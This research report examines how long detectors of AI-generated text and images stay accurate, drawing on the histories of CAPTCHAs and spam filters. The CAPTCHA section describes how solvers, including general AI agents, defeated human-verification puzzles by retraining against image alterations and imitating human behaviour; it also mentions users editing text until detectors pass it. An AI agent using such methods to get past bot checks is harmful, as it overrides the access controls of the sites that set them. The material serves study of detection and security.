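# How long detectors of AI-generated content stay useful: the evidence and the forecasts

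## What a detector does and when it stops being useful

A detector of AI-generated content is a procedure for judging whether a person or a machine made a given text, image, recording or video. A model that produces such material, like the one behind ChatGPT, is called a generator. Schools, publishers and online platforms use detectors to enforce rules about AI, and the verdicts can have serious consequences. In 2026 NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, ran a commercial detector over every submission to one of its tracks and rejected 178 of them (18.4%) without review, according to *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Nakajima and Mizuno, 2026).

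Detectors lose accuracy as newer generators replace the ones in use (generator turnover), even if nobody is trying to escape detection. They also lose accuracy when people deliberately change content so that a detector misses it (evasion). A published accuracy figure normally covers only generators and evasion methods that existed at the time of the test.

Researchers have not settled on a definition of what a detector should detect. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) treats a detector as a function that returns 1 if AI generated an item wholly or partly and 0 if a human created it. Geng and Poibeau (2025), in *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text*, object that "LLM-generated text" (text from a large language model) has no consistent meaning, because people edit model output and models polish people's drafts. The definition used affects measured accuracy.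 Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, used a benchmark whose lightest AI edits change a median of 2% of the words, and they counted those texts as AI prose. Pangram, the commercial detector they compared, applies its "AI-assisted" label only above a certain amount of editing, so they did not score it on those texts.

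### The main kinds of detector

A viewer can check for visible flaws, such as impossible anatomy, inconsistent shadows or garbled lettering, without any equipment. Elmas (2026), in *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May — For Now*, studied a year of activity on r/RealOrAI, a Reddit community whose members judge whether pictures and clips are real. Perceptual features like these accounted for 70% of the members' reasoning, while tracing an item to its source accounted for 4%. The community's collective verdict was right on 72.3% of the 285 posts with a confirmed answer. Visible flaws become less useful for detection over time because developers of generators treat them as defects and work to remove them.

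Statistical scores measure how predictable a text is to a language model. The model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and log-perplexity is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually appeared. Machine text tends to score low, but an odd prompt can raise the score. A GPT-4 paragraph about a capybara who is an astrophysicist, for example, is hard to predict for a model that has not been given the prompt. *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) introduced Binoculars, a detector that adjusts for this by dividing the log-perplexity by a second quantity, which measures how hard one model's predictions on the same text are, on average, for a closely related model to predict. The capybara paragraph had a higher perplexity than the average human text, but its ratio was 0.73,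 below the cut-off of 0.901, so Binoculars correctly classed it as machine-made. The method needs no training examples from the generator, but it assumes that the generator behaves similarly to the scoring models.

Trained classifiers learn the difference between human and AI text from examples. A developer typically gathers text from before 2022, when human authorship is fairly safe to assume, has language models rewrite it, and trains a neural network to separate the originals from the rewrites. Nakajima and Mizuno's own detectors each learned from 3,164 human abstracts and as many machine rewrites. Such detectors can fail on newer generators because, as Ren, Raghavan and Garg (2026) point out in *Hitting a Moving Target*, many boundaries can separate the training texts perfectly, but only some of them will also separate human text from the output of a later generator. In a recent variant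 that needs no special training, Desai and colleagues asked general-purpose models who had written a text. Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of fully AI-generated texts, the same share as Pangram 4.1, and wrongly flagged 0.01% of English human texts.

These approaches all work without help from the company that built the generator, while the remaining two kinds need it. *If generative AI is the answer, what is the question?* (2025) treats this as the main division in the field.

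A watermark is a hidden statistical signal that the generator's operator puts into the output, and a watermark reader tests for it. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) describes the result as a p-value, the probability of finding a pattern at least that strong in content that carries no watermark. A reader that flags only p-values below 0.01 should flag about 1% of unmarked items, and the developer can set that rate without making assumptions about how people write. A watermark reader still works on a new generator's output if the operator keeps watermarking it, but it cannot detect content from operators who don't use the watermark.

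Signed records of origin are metadata attached to the content, stating how a file was made and what made it. The metadata is cryptographically signed, and software checks the signature. The best-known standard is C2PA, named after the industry coalition behind it. A valid signature is strong evidence about the file that carries it, but a missing record proves little. Elmas notes that files often lose their metadata when people share them on social media. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites studies in which researchers removed, forged or degraded watermarks and provenance signals by relatively simple means.

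### From a score to a verdict

Most detectors give each item a score, and someone has to choose the threshold at which an item is flagged as AI-generated. Nakajima and Mizuno scored thousands of human-written abstracts that were not in their detectors' training data and set the threshold at the 99th percentile, so 1% of human abstracts score at or above it. The share of human-made items that a detector wrongly flags is its false positive rate (FPR), and the share of machine-made items that it flags is its true positive rate (TPR). For example, members of the r/RealOrAI community correctly identified 95 of 119 AI posts, a TPR of 80%, and wrongly called 55 of 166 real posts AI, an FPR of 33%.

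Raising the threshold lowers both the TPR and the FPR, so a TPR means little without the matching FPR. Researchers often summarise performance across all thresholds with the AUC, which is the chance that a detector scores a random machine-made item above a random human-made one. An AUC of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. Geng and Poibeau cite a test in which Binoculars had an AUC of 0.55 on text from Claude and at least 0.88 on text from several other models.

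A detector can have a high AUC and still be useless. Suppose detector A ranks 60% of machine-made texts above every human text and scatters the other 40% at random among the human ones. Its AUC is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.80, and at an FPR of 1% it catches about 60% of machine-made texts. Detector B ranks 5% of human texts above all the machine-made ones and the other 95% below them. Its AUC is higher, at 0.95, but at an FPR of 1% it catches no machine-made texts, because any threshold that flags only 1% of human texts is higher than every machine-made text's score. Hans and colleagues found that AUC often had no correlation with the TPR at FPRs below 1%, the range in which a school or journal would want to operate.

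What the person reading a verdict wants to know is different again: how likely is it that this flag is right? The answer depends on how common machine-made text is in the pile. If *p* is that share, then

share of flags that are right = (TPR × *p*) / (TPR × *p* + FPR × (1 − *p*)).

The table shows results for a detector with a false positive rate of 1% on 10,000 texts, of which 500 are machine-made. The two true positive rates come from Nakajima and Mizuno's tests on newly released models, where 95.4% was a typical result and 3.8% was the worst.

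| | TPR of 95.4% | TPR of 3.8% |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-made texts flagged, of 500 | 477 | 19 |
| Machine-made texts missed | 23 | 481 |
| Human texts flagged, of 9,500 | 95 | 95 |
| All flags | 572 | 114 |
| Share of flags that are right | 83% | 17% |

The detector treats human writing the same way in both columns, so it wrongly flags the same 95 people. But a flagged text is probably machine-made in the left-hand column and probably human-written in the right-hand one. Someone who watched only the number of flags would see it fall by four fifths and might conclude that people had stopped using AI.

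The share of texts that are AI-generated matters just as much. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) shows that if a detector catches 95% of AI-generated essays and wrongly flags 5% of human-written ones, only about 16% of its flags are right when 1% of essays are AI-generated, compared with 95% when half of them are.

### What can end, and how

A detector's useful life is the time, or the number of generator releases, during which its error rates stay good enough for a stated use. Whether they are good enough depends largely on the use. When Nakajima and Mizuno tested Pangram 3.3.2, it flagged one of 5,000 human abstracts and missed 319 of 400 rewrites by Muse-Glimmer, a Meta model from August 2026. With the same 10,000 texts as before, those rates would give about 101 correct flags and two false ones. A journal that wants strong evidence before accusing an author could still use the detector, but one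 that wants to keep machine-written abstracts out could not.

A detector's usefulness can also end in two senses, because a single version can become obsolete while the product continues. A frozen detector is one that nobody updates after release. The developer of a maintained detector regularly retrains it on output from new generators, so the product can outlast many frozen versions. Pangram is a maintained detector that went through several versions in 2026. *Pangram 3.1* (Emi, Thai and colleagues, 2026) documents version 3.1, which came out on 16 January. In May the company admitted in its release notes (Pangram, 2026) that some text from the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models had been passing as human, and it issued version 3.3 to address this. Version 3.3.2 followed on 18 May. The company retired version 3.3.2 four and a half months later, on 30 September, by which time Pangram 4 had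 replaced it.

A detection method can stay useful longer than any product built on it. *SnapJudge* (2026), which describes a detector for mathematical writing, reports that its text classifier caught 27% of proofs by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a model absent from its training data, while Pangram 4 caught 11%. After a small number of passages from GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 were added, making up about 1.5% of the training data, the *SnapJudge* classifier caught 65%. This is only one training run, and 65% is still mediocre, but the improvement indicates that the earlier failure was largely due to missing examples and could be fixed. A method stops being useful when training on new examples no longer helps. Trained text classifiers had not reached that point in mid-2026. Ren and colleagues could separate human from machine text almost perfectly, even one sentence at a time, whenever they had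 the right kind of training data.

The most familiar way a detector stops being useful is by missing too much generated content. Turnover of generators alone can cause this, and evasion speeds it up because evaders can adapt to a detector once its developer has released it. Ren and colleagues describe a user who keeps editing a generated text and resubmitting it until the detector labels it "human", while the detector stays fixed until its next retraining.

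False accusations can also make a detector unusable without any new generator, because human writing changes. When Ren and colleagues trained an existing word-frequency method on abstracts from 2010, it estimated that language models had written 15.1% of the sentences in abstracts from 2020, two years before ChatGPT, when the true figure was presumably near zero. Retraining on recent human text would be the obvious remedy, but since 2022 developers can no longer assume that text from the internet is human, and they may have to pay writers and supervise them. False accusations also increased among people judging by eye on r/RealOrAI, where the odds that the community would label a real post as AI rose by about 16% a month over Elmas's study period.

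Finally, upkeep can cost more than it is worth. The statistician Ambuj Tewari argues in *It's starting to look like we'll never come up with a good way…* (2025) that collecting fresh data and retraining is expensive, and that detectors still lag behind the generators they are meant to identify. Competition may matter as much as expense, because a cheaper rival can leave a detector with no reason to exist even while its error rates are excellent. Desai and colleagues, one of whom works for the company that makes Pangram, put the price of checking 1,000 documents at $27 with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and $376 with Pangram 4.1, for similar accuracy. These prices are weak evidence of what retraining costs the vendor, and Pangram was still growing, with monthly users rising from 2,700 in June 2025 to 120,000 in June 2026, according to The Decoder.

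### Months or releases

Nakajima and Mizuno argue for measuring a detector's useful life in model releases rather than years. In their tests, detection held up across most new versions and collapsed at a few, where the vocabulary of the machine's writing changed sharply. A detector would therefore lose little accuracy in a year with few releases, but a single release could make it useless immediately.

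The two counts also diverge because the pace of releases changes. Nakajima and Mizuno's list of models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba has seven versions dated from September 2024 to August 2025 and eleven in the following twelve months, three of them on the same day. In *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, Trišović (2026) measured how long researchers keep using a model in their methods and defined its lifespan as the time that use stays above half its peak. Each later release year was associated with a 23% shorter lifespan. At that rate, a model released three years after another would last less than half as long (0.77³ ≈ 0.46). The study leaves out the use of models for writing, so it is only indirect evidence about the texts that detectors are used on. Trišović also had to exclude models whose use was still rising, which may make recent models look shorter-lived than they are, but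 reports that the result holds when the sample includes only models above a minimum age.

A detector's useful life still needs to be measured in months as well as in generator releases. Contracts, budgets and school years follow the calendar, and a new rewriting tool for evading detection can appear between two releases. Text from old generators also stays in circulation, which complicates both measures. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025), which studies models trained to grade other models' answers, separates "future-proofing" from "backward-compatibility". A detector can likewise fail on older text after an update aimed at newer text.

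### Three precedents

ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so detectors of writing like ChatGPT's have a record of only about four years. CAPTCHAs, spam filters and steganalysis each have a record of more than two decades, so they can serve as a reference class, a set of past cases whose outcomes give a starting estimate for a new one.

CAPTCHAs are the puzzles, such as distorted letters or grids of photographs, that websites use to keep out automated programs. Like detectors, they are meant to tell humans from machines, and progress in AI makes them less effective even when nobody is trying to defeat them. Making them stricter also shuts out more real people. But a website can choose and replace its puzzle, whereas a detector has to judge whatever content it receives.

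Spam filters are the closest match to detectors in technique. Tewari notes that both learn from labelled examples to sort new text into two classes. Both face opponents who can test a message before sending it, and in both a false alarm can do more harm than a miss. However, spam filters get a steady supply of fresh labels from users who mark messages as junk. Ren and colleagues point out that a company such as Pangram does not learn who wrote the texts its customers submit.

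Like AI detection, steganalysis (the detection of messages hidden inside ordinary files) relies on faint statistical traces that people cannot see. Analysts usually look for these traces with a classifier trained on known hiding methods, which then has to handle methods and image sources missing from its training data. But everyone who hides a message wants it to stay hidden, and designers of hiding methods try to defeat the best available detectors. Most companies that release a new generator are not trying to evade detection, so the record of steganalysis may overstate how much the arrival of new generators alone weakens a detector.

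## The record of CAPTCHAs

### A test built on an unsolved problem

The search engine AltaVista introduced the first working CAPTCHA in 1997 to stop programs from registering web pages automatically. Visitors had to read slightly distorted characters, and the designers aimed only to defeat the text-recognition software then on the market. Von Ahn, Blum and colleagues (2003) set out a theory of such tests in *CAPTCHA*. To show why the tests were needed, they cited examples including a 1999 online poll on the best graduate school in computer science. Students at Carnegie Mellon and MIT wrote programs to vote for their own schools. Those two schools each finished with more than 21,000 votes, while no other school reached 1,000.

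Von Ahn and colleagues note that the human brain is itself a program, so nobody can prove that every program will fail a test that people pass. They borrowed a strategy from cryptography. Cryptographers assume that a mathematical problem, such as factoring very large numbers, is hard, and prove that anyone who breaks the encryption could also solve the problem. Von Ahn and colleagues replaced the mathematical problem with an unsolved AI problem. In their definition, a test is an (α, β, η)-CAPTCHA if at least a share α of people pass it with a probability above β, and if any program that passes with a probability above η could be used to solve an AI problem that researchers agree is hard. The test's code has to be public, so that nobody can break it merely by learning a secret. They called this "win-win" because either the test keeps programs out or somebody breaks it and solves a useful AI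 problem.

Repeating a CAPTCHA was expected to widen a small gap between people and programs. A program that passes 10% of the time passes twice in a row only 1% of the time. But repetition also shuts out people. If people pass 90% of the time and a program passes 60%, requiring nine passes in a row cuts the program's success rate to about 1%, but only 39% of people get through. Allowing a few failures lets more people through but requires even more tests. Once programs do as well as people, repetition can't separate them.

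### Distorted text

Carnegie Mellon researchers developed two text CAPTCHAs with Yahoo in 2000, according to *Gotta CAPTCHA 'Em All* (Guerar, Verderame and colleagues, 2021), a survey of 77 schemes. EZ-Gimpy showed one distorted English word. Gimpy showed seven words, and the user had to type any three. *Recognizing Objects in Adversarial Clutter* (Mori and Malik, 2003) describes a technique, designed for recognising objects in general, that solved EZ-Gimpy 92% of the time and Gimpy 33% of the time. SIAM News had reported the work by November 2002, in the article *Up to the Challenge*. Manuel Blum, one of the inventors of the CAPTCHAs, said in the article that he was delighted such a general method had worked, but Yahoo's Udi Manber said, "with my Yahoo hat on, there's more work to be done."

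Yahoo replaced its CAPTCHA in August 2004, but the new one did not last long. In *Using Machine Learning to Break Visual Human Interaction Proofs (HIPs)*, Chellapilla and Simard (2004) attacked six schemes with neural networks and solved between 4.9% and 66.2% of the puzzles, depending on the scheme. They solved 45.7% of Yahoo's new puzzles and 34.4% of its old ones, so the replacement was weaker against this kind of attack. By their standard, people should pass a good CAPTCHA more than 80% of the time and programs less than 0.01% of the time.

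Microsoft used a text CAPTCHA at Hotmail from 2002 and repeatedly adjusted it to make the characters hard to separate. Yan and El Ahmad (2008), in *A Low-cost Attack on a Microsoft CAPTCHA*, separated the characters correctly in more than 90% of puzzles and estimated that a program could solve about 60% of the puzzles. They did the work in summer 2007 but kept it confidential until April 2008 at Microsoft's request.

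In *Text-based CAPTCHA Strengths and Weaknesses* (2011), Bursztein, Martin and Mitchell then tested 15 schemes from popular websites. They considered the 0.01% standard too ambitious and counted a scheme as broken if a program solved at least 1% of its puzzles. By this measure they broke 13 schemes, and in five of those they solved at least half the puzzles. The two they did not break were Google's own scheme and reCAPTCHA, a service that Google also owned. reCAPTCHA was also hard for people. In earlier tests, paid human solvers got at most 72–75% of its puzzles right, compared with 89–98% for four other schemes. Darknet reported that the payment company Authorize.net and the news site Digg both switched to reCAPTCHA after the 2011 tests.

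The switch gave them about two more years. In *Multi-digit Number Recognition from Street View Imagery using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Goodfellow, Bulatov and colleagues (2013) reported a network that transcribed the hardest category of reCAPTCHA puzzles with 99.8% accuracy. The researchers worked on Google's Street View and reCAPTCHA teams. They had built the network to read house numbers for maps, and it had already helped them extract close to 100 million. This resembles generator turnover more than evasion, since the decisive advance came from work on another problem.

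Redesigning the puzzles no longer helped much. In *The End is Nigh*, Bursztein, Aigrain and colleagues (2014) used one algorithm, without adjusting it, on eight schemes or versions of schemes and solved between 5.3% and 55.2% of the puzzles in each. reCAPTCHA had introduced heavier distortion between 2011 and 2013, but the algorithm's success rate barely changed, from 22.7% to 22.3%. Baidu, a Chinese search company, had switched to hollow letters, and the rate rose from 38.7% to 55.2%. This attack threatened the whole method, whereas earlier ones had defeated only particular versions. On the web page for their 2011 paper, Bursztein and colleagues now warn that its advice to designers is obsolete.

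### Why finding the characters was harder than reading them

A program that solves text CAPTCHAs in the traditional way first finds where each character is (segmentation) and then identifies it (recognition). If it separates all the characters correctly in a share *s* of puzzles, and then reads each one correctly with probability *r*, it solves a puzzle of *n* characters with probability

*s* × *r*ⁿ.

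In Chellapilla and Simard's tests of six CAPTCHA schemes, the rate of recognizing individual characters was between 82% and 96% for every scheme, while the rate of separating the characters correctly ranged from 10% to 95%. Google's puzzles had 6.5 characters on average. The program separated the characters correctly in 10.2% of them and recognized 89.3% of individual characters, which gives an overall success rate of 4.9%. With perfect separation, it would have solved 48%.

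Recognizing characters was easier for a program than finding them. Once it knows where a character is, it only has to choose among a few dozen letters and digits. To find the characters, it must examine many positions and reject everything that isn't a character, such as stray arcs or the joined halves of two letters. Chellapilla and Simard pointed out that these false candidates are too varied to sample properly for training. The program must also pick the right combination of candidates, and there are 125,970 ways to choose 8 from 20. Designers therefore pushed letters together and added arcs that looked like parts of letters. People could still read the result fairly easily.

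The advantage lasted about a decade, until researchers stopped treating segmentation and recognition as separate steps. The 2014 algorithm of Bursztein and colleagues scored many possible ways of cutting up the image and favoured those whose pieces looked most like characters, so recognition guided segmentation. Goodfellow and colleagues gave a neural network the whole image, *X*. The network estimated the probability of each possible length *L* and of each possible character *Sᵢ* at each position, and multiplied them to get the probability of a complete answer:

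P(*S* = *s* | *X*) = P(*L* = *n* | *X*) × P(*S*₁ = *s*₁ | *X*) × … × P(*Sₙ* = *sₙ* | *X*).

The network was trained on images paired with full answers. It learned to locate the characters as part of learning to read, so nobody had to write rules for locating them.

### Image selection

Websites also turned to photographs, as in Asirra, which required users to tell cats from dogs. Guerar and colleagues report that a classifier with 82.7% accuracy on single photographs passed 10.3% of whole Asirra tests. In 2014 Google moved from distorted text to reCAPTCHA v2, which requires some users to select every picture in a grid that shows, say, a bus. In 2016 software by Sivakorn and colleagues passed 70.8% of these challenges and 83.5% of similar ones at Facebook.

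Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer (2024), in *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2*, raised the success rate to 100%. They put the previous best at 68–71%, although Guerar and colleagues list an earlier attack that reached 79% and 88% on two variants. The solver always got through eventually, though it got some puzzles wrong. Its classifier identified 82.4% of test images correctly, and in one series of runs it needed a median of 13 challenges to get through. But Plesner and colleagues found no significant difference between the number of challenges people needed and the number the solver needed.

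A competitor, hCaptcha, was also vulnerable. *A Low-Cost Attack against the hCaptcha System* (Hossen and Hei, 2021) describes an attack that solved 259 of 270 challenges on live websites (95.9%), in under 19 seconds each on average and without a graphics processor. The challenges used only nine categories of object, and a public dataset already contained labelled photographs of all nine.

The "win-win" argument held only in part. Mori and Malik's technique and Goodfellow's network advanced the recognition of objects and text. But Guerar and colleagues also describe successful attacks that exploited flaws in particular designs without solving the AI problem. One passed HumanAuth, an image test, 92% of the time.

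### Scoring behaviour and browser history

Google was already using more than the puzzle to judge visitors when its text CAPTCHA failed. Engadget's *Google's latest Street View algorithm beats its bot-sniffing security system* (2014) reports that in April 2014 Google said it relied on several clues, not only the text visitors typed. Google did not say what the clues were, which departed from the founding theory that a CAPTCHA must not rely on secrets. With reCAPTCHA v2, established users usually only tick a box, and Google shows the picture puzzle when their browsing history, mouse movements and other evidence aren't convincing enough. reCAPTCHA v3 has no puzzle. It calculates a risk score, and each website restricts visitors who score below a threshold it chooses.

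Plesner and colleagues found evidence that reCAPTCHA v2 relies heavily on cookies and browser history. In one experiment, their solver worked from a single internet address and passed 20 sessions with a modest number of challenges. In the 21st, it kept receiving new challenges until the researchers gave up after about 200. The program could solve the pictures, but it was stopped because reCAPTCHA treated the visitor as suspicious. Spam filters came to use a sender's reputation in a similar way.

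Programs can imitate behaviour too. Two Chinese services, GeeTest and NetEase, check how a user drags a slider into place. Guerar and colleagues report attacks that passed these checks 96% and 98% of the time by simulating human movement. Scoring also creates a new kind of false alarm. The computer scientist Mauro Migliardi says in Communications of the ACM's *Verification Systems Face an Identity Crisis* that people who delete their browsing data to protect their privacy "look like a machine". Websites that use v3 often send visitors with poor scores to v2's puzzles, so v2 remains in use as a fallback.

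### General AI agents

The solvers described so far were built for CAPTCHAs or trained on similar images. From 2025, researchers also tested general-purpose models that operate a web browser. In *Open CaptchaWorld* (2025), a benchmark of 20 modern puzzle types, the best agent used OpenAI's o3 and solved 40.0%, while people solved 93.3%. Halligan, an agent described in *Are CAPTCHAs Still Bot-hard?*, solved 60.7% of 2,600 challenges of 26 types. Roundtable's *Benchmarking Leading AI Agents Against CAPTCHAs* reports success rates on reCAPTCHA v2 of 60% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5 did much worse because it reasoned for so long that the challenges expired.

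These agents had roughly the same weakness as the text solvers of 2004. *COGNITION* (2025) found that models could solve recognition puzzles but often failed when they had to place a dot precisely, click objects in order or count dice. In *HLL*, Song, Su and colleagues (2026) tested eight leading models and found that performance collapsed when the task required a valid sequence of actions as well as a correct answer.

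Some of these gaps are closing. *CaptchaMind* (2026) describes a model that solved 71.0% of real-world puzzles after training on generated ones with annotated reasoning steps. In September 2026, a member of OpenAI Labs showed GPT-6 Astra passing all 48 levels of an "I'm not a robot" test, according to Zheng (2026) in *Astra 非机器人验证 48 关全通，再见 reCAPTCHA！*. The same month, Anthropic published a transcript in which one of its most powerful Claude models had to pick the odd shape out of a set and wavered until the puzzle expired. Schneier (2026) discusses the case in *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?*. The demonstration and the single failure don't establish a success rate, but together they indicate that the agents' performance is still uneven.

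Specialised and general solvers also work well in combination. Schneier (2026), in *Training AIs to Solve CAPTCHAs*, reproduces the abstract of a study that paired a fast image detector with a slower general model and solved 85.4% of puzzles. A website could reduce the fast detector's accuracy to 0% by altering the images, but the alterations did not affect the general model, and its answers were used to retrain the detector. In a simulated year of monthly changes to the alterations, the solver recovered every time. A real website could change more than the alterations, so the simulation probably overstates how well the solver would do. It still suggests that regular small updates are a weak defence against an attacker who also retrains.

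### How long the schemes lasted

The table gives the first serious published break of each scheme with usable dates. Some schemes were quietly redesigned, so a single row can cover several versions.

| Scheme | Deployed | First serious published break | Time to break | Withdrawal or last known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Distorted text* | | | | |
| EZ-Gimpy (Yahoo) | 2000 | November 2002, 92% | About 2 years | Replaced August 2004 |
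| Microsoft (Hotmail) | 2002 | April 2008, about 60% | About 6 years | In use in 2007 |
| Yahoo, second version | August 2004 | 2004, 45.7% | Months | Replaced by 2014 |
| reCAPTCHA v1 | 2008 | December 2013, 99.8% | About 5 years | Google moved to v2 from 2014 |
| Megaupload | 2010 | 2011, 50% or more | About 1 year | In use in 2011 |
| *Image selection* | | | | |
| reCAPTCHA v2 (also scores behaviour) | 2014 | 2016, 70.8% | About 2 years | **Still in use** |
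| hCaptcha | 2019 or earlier | 2021, 95.9% | 2 years or more | **Still in use** |
| *Behaviour* | | | | |
| GeeTest slider | 2020 or earlier | 2021 or earlier, 96% | Unknown | **Still in use** |

The median of the seven known intervals is about two years. Guerar and colleagues likewise conclude that attackers broke most of the 77 schemes in their survey within a few years. Both results are biased, because researchers choose prominent schemes that they expect to break and seldom publish failures. The intervals for individual schemes are also rough. For reCAPTCHA v1, Bursztein and colleagues mention an effective attack on the 2011 version that predates the one in the table, so five years is an upper limit. Attackers who profit from a break have no reason to publish it.

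The two schemes that lasted longest, Microsoft's and reCAPTCHA v1, used characters that were hard to separate, and their owners kept revising them. Revision protected the audio version of reCAPTCHA, an alternative for blind users, only temporarily. Guerar and colleagues report that the first attack solved 45% of its puzzles exactly. A later solver succeeded on only 1.5% because the recordings by then contained background noise that resembled speech. But other researchers solved 52% of the 2013 version and 85% of the one released in 2017.

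### Why broken schemes stayed in service

reCAPTCHA v2 has been in service for about ten years since its first serious break. That makes little sense if a CAPTCHA is a lock, but the premise was economic from the start, as Rijo (2026), in *Explaining CAPTCHA*, notes: the task should be cheap for a person and expensive for software. Chellapilla and Simard's 0.01% standard is really a ratio of prices. If an automated attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, each success costs *c*/*p* on average. If a hired person charges *h* for each solved puzzle, the program is cheaper only when *p* is greater than *c*/*h*. They took that ratio to be about 1 in 10,000. A website that limits attempts from each address, or forces the attacker to run a full browser or a slow AI model, raises *c*. At a ratio of 1 in 100, a program that solves 0.5% of the puzzles costs twice as much as a person.

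Paid human solving also limits how much any CAPTCHA can achieve. A bot can forward the puzzle to a remote worker, who sends back the answer for a small payment. No redesign can prevent this without also shutting out ordinary users, so the price of human solving is the most a puzzle can cost an attacker, however hard it is for machines. A new automated attack therefore changes little unless it costs less than human solving. Bursztein and colleagues wrote in 2014 that their algorithm, which had solved every text scheme they tried, was more costly to reproduce than hiring cheap labour. Outsiders could not always tell which method attackers were using. When spam from Microsoft's Windows Live accounts surged in early 2008, analysts found a bot that sent its puzzles to a remote server and got 30–35% of them right. Yan and El Ahmad could not say whether a program or low-paid workers were supplying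 the answers.

Operators had reasons besides security to keep the puzzles. People who solved reCAPTCHA v1 helped digitise old books, and hCaptcha pays websites for answers that companies use to train AI. In one of the largest switches, Cloudflare, which runs security services for websites, replaced reCAPTCHA with hCaptcha in April 2020. It cited privacy and cost rather than security, according to Hossen and Hei.

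This economic logic applies to AI detectors only where they serve as a deterrent. A platform that wants less machine-made spam can benefit from a detector that misses half of it, if evading the detector costs spammers money. A teacher judging one essay gets no such benefit, and a student who is wrongly flagged can't just try again, as someone who fails a CAPTCHA can.

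## The record of spam filters

Early spam filters were lists of hand-written rules. The programmer Paul Graham found that flagging every email with the word "click" would catch 79.7% of his spam, with a false positive rate of 1.2%. But after about six months of writing rules, he still struggled to catch the last few percent, and stricter rules flagged more innocent mail. In *A Plan for Spam* (2002), he proposed that filters instead learn from the words in each user's mail.

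### A filter that learns from words

Graham started with about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 legitimate ones. If a word occurs *b* times in the spam and *g* times in the legitimate mail, and the two collections hold *N*ₛ and *N*ₗ messages, the word's spam probability is

*p* = (*b*/*N*ₛ) / (*b*/*N*ₛ + 2*g*/*N*ₗ).

The 2 biases the filter towards letting mail through, because Graham thought that losing a real email was about ten times worse than receiving a spam. The program keeps *p* between 0.01 and 0.99 and gives a word it has never seen 0.4. When a message arrives, the program takes the fifteen words whose probabilities are furthest from 0.5 and combines them:

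*P* = *p*₁*p*₂…*p*ₙ / (*p*₁*p*₂…*p*ₙ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ)).

This is a "naive Bayes" filter. It's naive because it treats each word as independent evidence, although words such as "special" and "offer" tend to occur together.

One spam that Graham analysed contained the words "madam" (spam probability 0.99), "investment" (0.86) and "sorry" (0.08). The product of these probabilities is 0.99 × 0.86 × 0.08 = 0.0681, and the product of their complements is 0.01 × 0.14 × 0.92 = 0.0013. That gives *P* = 0.0681 / (0.0681 + 0.0013) = 0.98, above Graham's threshold of 0.9. Adding "shortest" (0.047), from the same email, lowers *P* to 0.72, and the message would get through.

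Graham reported missing fewer than 5 spams in 1,000, with no false positives. Those figures cover only his own mail, which he also used to train the filter, but he considered this individual training an advantage. "Lisp", the name of a programming language, was common in his legitimate mail and absent from his spam, and a spammer could not know which words each recipient's filter treated as signs of legitimate mail. One spam that got through happened to mention three other programming languages and the name of a friend.

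He also thought spammers had a weakness they could not remove: "they have to deliver their message, whatever it is." A sales pitch will look different from most people's ordinary mail however the spammer words it. Detectors of AI-generated text lack this advantage, since a machine-written essay can contain only things a student would also write.

### How long single rules lasted

SpamAssassin, a widely used open-source filter, combines several methods, including a word-probability filter and hundreds of hand-written rules. It adds points to a message's score for each rule the message matches, and normally flags the message at 5 points. Each rule tests for one trick, such as a misspelling of "Viagra", so researchers can use the rules to see which tricks spammers kept using.

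In *Observed Trends in Spam Construction Techniques* (2006), Pu and Webb applied 495 SpamAssassin tests to three years of spam from a public archive, an average of 38,889 messages a month, and tracked the share of messages that triggered each test. The study was part of Georgia Tech's *DoI* project on attacks that bury useful information in noise. *Spam Construction Trends*, by Irwin and Friedman, reports the results and repeats the study on 169,274 messages collected in South Africa.

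Pu and Webb classed 236 of the tests (48%) as "extinct", meaning that use of the trick had fallen to zero or nearly zero. Another 64 (13%) showed "co-existence", meaning that spammers were still using the trick at the end of the study although the filter could detect it. The remaining 195 fluctuated or mixed the two patterns. Irwin and Friedman found a similar share of extinct tests (51%) but more co-existence (31%). They had to devise their own criteria because Pu and Webb had not published theirs. Irwin and Friedman's "extinct" group includes tests that hardly ever matched anything, so the share of tricks that spammers took up and then abandoned is lower than 51%.

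*Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution* (Guerra, Guedes and colleagues, 2010) compared six SpamAssassin releases and ran each on 2.2 million spam messages from 1998 to 2010. Its counts of removed rules allow a rough estimate of how long a rule lasted. If every rule is equally likely to be removed in any month, the half-life is the number of months × ln 2 / −ln(share of rules kept).

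| Between releases | Months | Rules at the start | Removed by the end | Implied half-life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2002 to July 2003 | 9 | 655 | 347 (53%) | 8 months |
| July 2003 to June 2004 | 11 | 591 | 315 (53%) | 10 months |
| June 2004 to June 2005 | 12 | 463 | 122 (26%) | 27 months |
| June 2005 to January 2007 | 19 | 500 | 231 (46%) | 21 months |
| January 2007 to June 2009 | 29 | 636 | 253 (40%) | 40 months |

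Over the whole period, the rules' half-life was about 19 months. The apparent slowdown in removals may be partly an artefact, because short-lived rules are removed first, so a long gap between releases mostly measures how long the durable ones last. A removed rule had not necessarily failed. Spammers may have given up a trick because filters caught it, though they had usually moved on to something else.

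Some tricks almost disappeared after SpamAssassin began to detect them. Invalid Outlook message identifiers fell from 23% of spam to 1%, and subject lines in capitals fell from 13% to 1%. But illegal characters in the subject line rose from 1% to 5% after SpamAssassin added a rule for them in 2003, and became less common only after 2008.

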